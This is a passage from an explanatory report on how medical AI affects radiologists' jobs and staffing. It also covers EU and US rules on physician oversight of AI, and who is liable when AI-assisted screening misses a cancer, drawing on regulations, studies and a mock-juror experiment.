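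Herpfer's explanation is that reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other physicians, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. When software speeds up one task, they spend more time on the others.

The law also protects these jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that payment, however good the AI was. Radiologists' employment since 2016 therefore shows what happens when hospitals adopt AI but physician review is still required. We can infer little from it about what would happen if Katz got the rules changed.

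### Job cuts and hiring freezes

There appears to be no documented case of a hospital citing AI as the reason for cutting clinical posts or freezing clinical hiring. The closest example is MaineHealth, a system of nine hospitals, which in July 2026 eliminated 83 information technology and analytics positions, none of which involved treating patients. It attributed the cuts to federal policy, lower payments and "advancing technology", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems cutting IT jobs, coding roles* (2026).

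Hospitals have cut clinical jobs. Becker's ASC Review's *Hospital, health system layoffs in 2025* lists 69 rounds of layoffs in the United States, including some at Alameda Health System in California, which blamed federal funding cuts, and Arkansas Heart Hospital, which blamed rising costs and lower payments. In February 2026, PeaceHealth announced 94 layoffs in Washington state that included nurses, according to *4 hospital, health system layoffs in February*, also from Becker's. The University of Vermont's health system eliminated 199 positions, citing state demands to reduce spending, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Layoff Tracker*.

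In the UK, 36 percent of radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists at some point in 2025, up from 19 percent in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS hiring bans on radiologists and cancer doctors double in a year*. The college points to hospitals' financial pressures and does not mention AI.

This absence of cases is weak evidence that AI eliminates no clinical jobs. Employers choose which reasons to give for layoffs, and lists of layoffs don't include posts that departments left empty because software had taken over some of the work. Miller and Mutha (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Health Workforce*, found limited evidence on how AI affects health workers, most of it concepts and commentary. But any losses so far must be small compared with the growth of the health sector, which accounted for roughly 95 percent of net new American jobs in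 January 2026, according to an opinion piece in Newsday.

### Why cheaper care can mean more work

Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2026 that AI may eventually increase the number of clinicians. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* summarizes his reasons. One is the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once technology makes it more efficient. For example, many more people had cataract surgery after it became quicker and safer. Khullar also argues that the amount of work isn't fixed, since AI may lead to new treatments that someone will have to provide.

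His third argument is O-ring theory, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. One bad step can ruin a long process, so once AI does some steps well, the remaining human steps may become more valuable. For example, a perfect diagnosis does little good if nobody persuades the patient to take the treatment.

AI can also create work by detecting more abnormalities that need follow-up. According to the Hindustan Times, Khullar argues that each task may get shorter while the total amount of care grows. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls than the other group, a difference that could be due to chance, and AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers. These numbers are small compared with the 48,444 readings saved, but a woman with cancer may need a surgeon, a pathologist, an oncologist and years of check-ups. Work may therefore shift from the radiologists who read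 mammograms to the people who treat cancer. Hernström and colleagues expect earlier detection to reduce treatment costs, which would offset some of this.

Whether the Jevons paradox saves jobs depends on how much demand grows. If AI cuts the labor per case by 44 percent, the number of cases has to rise by 79 percent to keep the same number of people employed. Radiology caseloads grew by only 25 percent in about seven years. Demand for screening is also limited by the guidelines on who is eligible. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), new American guidelines made roughly 20 million more women eligible in 2024, and the country does about 40 million mammograms a year. If all of these women were screened every second year, the number of mammograms would rise by 25 percent. Physicians can order CT scans for far more reasons, so the paradox is more plausible for CT.

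Khullar accepts that AI could replace some types of health care jobs. He shows that the number of clinicians need not fall when each task takes fewer hours, but not that demand for care will grow fast enough to keep it from falling. Someone also has to pay for the extra care. Axios reports that PitchBook, which sells research to investors, projects that AI will increase the use of health care so much over the next five to seven years that the American system will reach a financial "breaking point".

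### Too few physicians to begin with

Where clinicians are in short supply, the time AI saves can go toward making up for the missing staff. If a department has enough work for ten radiologists but employs only seven, AI would have to do 30 percent of the work before the department had anyone to spare. Many departments are in roughly this position. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the UK was short 1,953 radiologists in 2024 and would be short 3,646 by 2029. Imaging Technology News reports that 79 percent of US practices in one survey were short of breast radiologists.

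Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, but it does not seem to reduce radiologists' overall workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope, partly because staff have to spend time introducing and monitoring it. Meanwhile, demand for complex scans is growing about twice as fast as the workforce.

But a shortage doesn't guarantee that hospitals will hire. The UK's hiring freezes spread while it was short of almost 2,000 radiologists, because a department can need a radiologist but lack the money to hire one. If AI saved time in such a department, managers might keep the post empty. The college calls the freezes a false economy, since UK hospitals spent £325 million in 2024 on outsourced readings, overtime and temporary staff, enough for 2,910 radiologists' salaries. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

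Staffing also varies between countries. Sweden, where the MASAI trial took place, has 270 radiologists per million people, while Bulgaria has 51, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Where radiologists are scarce, the same software can extend care without threatening anyone's job. Suppose 10,000 women in a region need breast screening every year, and the region's only radiologist for breast screening can do 10,000 readings a year. At MASAI's rates, double reading would cover about 4,800 women and find 24 cancers. Reading with AI would cover about 8,700 women and find 55. The radiologist would do the same number of readings either way, and a physician would still look at every screened woman's mammogram.

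This assumes that software tested on Swedish women with one brand of scanner works as well elsewhere. The region would have to check that. Rajiva Gupta, the internist near Delhi who warned against AI-only care for the poor, makes the same point in the Hindustan Times. He would let AI take over low-risk administrative work in India first, and clinical tasks only after tests on Indian patients.

In a region with no radiologist, requiring a physician to approve every reading would mean no screening unless someone elsewhere could read the images. Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, makes a similar argument. Axios reported that its founders told critics the greatest risk is to keep relying on a system that can't meet demand. Utah's medical board called in April 2026 for the state to suspend the program, but the state agencies refused.

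If AI screened mammograms without a radiologist, patients would still need physicians afterward. A woman whose mammogram the AI flags needs a biopsy, a pathologist to examine it and, if she has cancer, a surgeon. If her region can't provide these, she would get a warning but no treatment, so the region may have to hire more clinicians before the AI is of much use to her.

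## What the law requires and who is liable for an error

A region without a radiologist can offer AI screening only if the law allows the software to work without one. Most rules for medical AI in Europe and the United States don't require a physician to approve each output. The main European rule requires developers and hospitals to make human oversight possible. This is a weaker duty, because a hospital can authorize a physician to reject outputs but not require her to review them.

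### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

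None of this requires a physician to approve every output, although lawmakers did include an approval requirement in the same article for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) read the act more strictly. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, they argue that it rules out fully autonomous decision support and makes physicians the overseers. But the act's article on oversight refers only to "natural persons", not physicians specifically, and ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. A hospital could therefore plausibly comply by auditing a sample of reports from a cautious AI X-ray reader.

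The European Commission's *Article 26* covers organizations that use high-risk AI systems, including hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. This is stricter in one respect than a rule that only requires a physician to approve each output, because a clinic that gives her one minute per output may be failing to support her even if she approves every one.

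Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A summary by the law firm Cobalt, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that medical devices fall under the later date.

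Even then, many high-risk systems will be exempt, because the act will cover those already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where medical device law already protects patients as well as the AI Act does, and it can then limit the overlapping duties. It could limit the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

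The Medical Device Regulation is the main European safety law for these systems until 2028. It requires an independent body to certify most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and it makes manufacturers supply clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. It doesn't require a physician to approve each output. For example, Oxipit's software, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, has European certification.

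### When the FDA leaves software alone

In the United States, physician review can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must give recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgment. Finally, it must let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

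A program that finds clots on CT scans fails the first condition, however carefully a radiologist checks its results. A program that lists possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and blood results may meet all four. To satisfy the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also warn when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

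The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that offered a single recommendation counted as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program could therefore recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and previous treatment.

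The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device because it thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test could go unregulated, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the revision moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but still didn't define "time-critical".

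A family physician who has a minute for each output has little time to review it either, even if none of her decisions is urgent. The exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to let her review its output, and nobody has to confirm that she does. Some software therefore avoids FDA scrutiny even though the physicians using it may never review its output.

The guidance is not legally binding and concerns developers rather than physicians. The FDA also does not always require a physician to approve the results of the devices it regulates. It authorized IDx-DR to screen for eye disease without that approval.

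### Assessing software somewhat like a physician

Generative AI fits these rules poorly because users can ask it almost anything. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests testing such devices for competence, an approach loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. Developers would first run benchmark tests, which Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares to board exams. They would then have to confirm that the device works in clinical use. Monitoring after launch would depend on the risk.

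The second stage matters most, because people using LLMs in the Oxford study did much worse than the LLMs did alone. Crowell also advises companies to check whether regulators might see their output as directing action, even if they market it as information. If regulators did, a developer could no longer lower its obligations simply by calling a recommendation informational.

The FDA is taking comments on the paper until October 19, 2026, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The proposal to license autonomous AI goes further, because a license would determine whether software may practice medicine as well as whether it may be sold.

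### State laws that require a clinician

Several US states do require a human decision, but some of these laws bind insurers and others bind the people who provide care.

| State | Whom the law binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California | Health insurers | Only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | Health insurers | A medical director must personally review each such refusal |
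| Texas | Care providers | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about it |
| Illinois | Therapists and companies that offer therapy | A licensed professional must review and approve treatment plans that AI generates |

The California and Arizona laws protect patients from coverage denials made by an algorithm, but they don't stop a hospital from using AI to diagnose patients without a physician. The Illinois law comes closest to the German resolution Ic-147, but it covers only mental health care. Utah's prescription program, by contrast, loosens the requirement for physician involvement.

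### The AI misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees

In a hypothetical case, a woman has a chest X-ray because of a cough. The AI marks nothing, and the radiologist reports the X-ray as normal. Eighteen months later, another physician finds lung cancer that has spread, and in hindsight the tumor is visible on the first X-ray. The woman could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer, but she would have to prove something different against each.

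A patient who sues the radiologist over a missed tumor generally has to prove fault. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that courts ask whether a professional departed from the accepted standard of care, and usually rely on expert witnesses. In this case, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumor. The AI's agreement with the radiologist is not a defense in itself, though the radiologist may cite it as evidence that the tumor was hard to see.

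The patient must also prove that the delay harmed her, which is often difficult with cancer. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had mistaken a man's cancerous lump for harmless fatty tissue. The delay cut the man's estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent, but he lost the case because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Many American states allow compensation for a lost chance. In Germany, a physician who makes a gross error has to prove that the error did not cause the harm.

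The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of a radiologist it employs. The patient can also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it never tested the software on its own patients or gave radiologists too little time. Once Article 26 applies, a breach of it could support such a claim, although the AI Act has no rules on who pays compensation. But the patient would need records to support her claim, and if the hospital kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, they would be gone a year before anyone found her cancer.

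European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software, including AI, replaces the product liability rules of 1985, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

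One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. Suppose the manufacturer accurately claimed a sensitivity of 90 percent, so that everyone expected the software to miss 10 of every 100 cancers. If it actually missed more at this hospital because of a fault, the chance that the fault explains this particular miss is

chance = (actual miss rate − expected miss rate) / actual miss rate

This assumes that the fault only added misses to those that would have happened anyway. If the software's sensitivity at the hospital was 85 percent, it missed 15 cancers in 100, 5 of them because of the fault, so the chance that the fault caused the patient's miss is 5 in 15, or 33 percent. At a sensitivity of 70 percent, the chance is 20 in 30, or 67 percent. In a court that asks whether the fault more likely than not caused the miss, she would need to show that the sensitivity was below 80 percent. That would be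 hard to show from her case alone, because a hospital needs dozens of cancers to detect a decline of that size, as the breast screening example showed.

Under the directive, courts must presume a defect, causation or both if the patient shows they are likely and technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, according to Chambers' *Defective by Design*. She does not need to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this presumption, according to DataGuidance.

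Under Germany's new law, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made her claim plausible with facts and evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court can order disclosure from others, such as suppliers and market regulators, but their refusal doesn't create that presumption.

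Under the directive, a third party's mistake, such as a radiologist's failure to catch the error, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital. The patient still has to show that a correct alarm would have changed the outcome. The experiments on automation bias, in which radiologists often followed the software's advice, might help her.

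The old rules continue to apply to products that were on the market before December 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that under the new rules, courts will take into account that manufacturers can still correct faults through updates after the sale.

The EU has not made it easier to sue physicians or hospitals. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims easier when AI was involved, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

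Under the learned intermediary doctrine in the United States, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients about a prescription drug or device by warning the physician. Keeping a physician in the loop may therefore reduce the manufacturer's liability as well as the patient's risk. Owens reports that, beyond such general doctrines, the United States has largely not addressed who is liable for AI errors.

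### The AI finds the cancer and the radiologist overrides it

Now suppose the software had marked the tumor and the radiologist had dismissed the mark as a blood vessel. The legal test for her is the same, but the patient has much better evidence. The record shows that the software drew the radiologist's attention to the right spot on a known date, and her lawyer will have to explain why she dismissed the mark.

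She may have a good explanation for dismissing the flag. Most flags from the clot detector in the earlier example were false. If the X-ray software is similar, a radiologist who dismisses most of its flags is usually right, and a competent colleague might have dismissed this one too. A court would have to judge her decision by what she could see at the time, setting aside the fact that the patient had cancer.

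The claim against the manufacturer is now much weaker, because the software worked as intended. The patient might still argue that the display hid the warning, or that the software raised so many false alarms that radiologists learned to ignore it. She could also sue the hospital over the false alarms if the hospital chose the alert threshold, or if its radiologists had no time to check each flag properly.

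### What mock jurors decided

Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's finding might affect a malpractice case in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). In an online experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether it had found the problem.

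| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist missed a problem that the AI had found, 13 to 17 percentage points more people sided with the patient than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, only slightly fewer people sided with the patient than when there was no AI, and that difference could be due to chance. Based on these figures, AI adds to a radiologist's legal risk when she wrongly disagrees with it, but gives her little protection when both are wrong.

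Some participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this information cut the share who sided with the patient after a correct alarm from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. In the cancer case, the share fell only to 73.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore have good reason to present the software's error rate, if the hospital had measured it.

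The experiment is only a rough guide to how courts decide, because its participants gave individual opinions on a short description. A real jury deliberates after hearing expert witnesses from both sides and a judge's instructions. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and in Germany judges decide them. The participants also didn't have to decide whether earlier treatment would have helped. If it wouldn't have, a claim can fail even when the radiologist was clearly at fault. The results may still matter outside court if they influence what lawyers will settle for, or if radiologists hear about them and stop overriding the AI.

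### Whether the person who approves should answer

Resolution Ic-147 demands a physician's approval and also asks lawmakers to free physicians from liability for an AI system's malfunctions. Rubenbauer and colleagues want physicians freed from liability for errors inherent in the system, and they want a law that clearly divides liability between manufacturers, operators and users.

The best argument for the exemption is that the physician may become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to others. Courts can divide liability among several parties, but Giorgetti and colleagues fear that the physician will bear more of it than her actual influence justifies. They fear this would protect the manufacturer and the hospital, even if the hospital designed the workflow that left her no time to check.

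Parsons and Rodman take the other side, arguing from accountability. A radiologist who could blame every missed tumor on the AI system would have less reason to search the X-ray herself.

Fault-based law already partly reconciles the two. If no competent physician could have noticed the malfunction, and the physician who approved the output had no other reason to doubt it, she has met the standard of care and should not be liable. An exemption therefore changes the outcome mainly when she could have noticed the error, which is when her approval is supposed to protect the patient. In the invented X-ray case, the software's failure to detect the tumor was a system error, but the radiologist also missed the tumor and may have been able to see it.

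The delegates still have a point about uncertainty. A physician may have to defend a lawsuit for years before a court agrees that the fault lay elsewhere, and an expert reviewing the case may find the tumor easy to see because they already know where it is. But a broad exemption could leave the patient with nobody to sue, particularly if the software is old enough to fall under the previous product liability rules and she can't prove a defect.

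Lawmakers could instead require the hospital to compensate the patient first and let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The patient would not have to work out whether the software or the radiologist caused the error. The radiologist would still answer to her employer and licensing body for a careless approval, and the hospital would have a financial reason to give her enough time to check.
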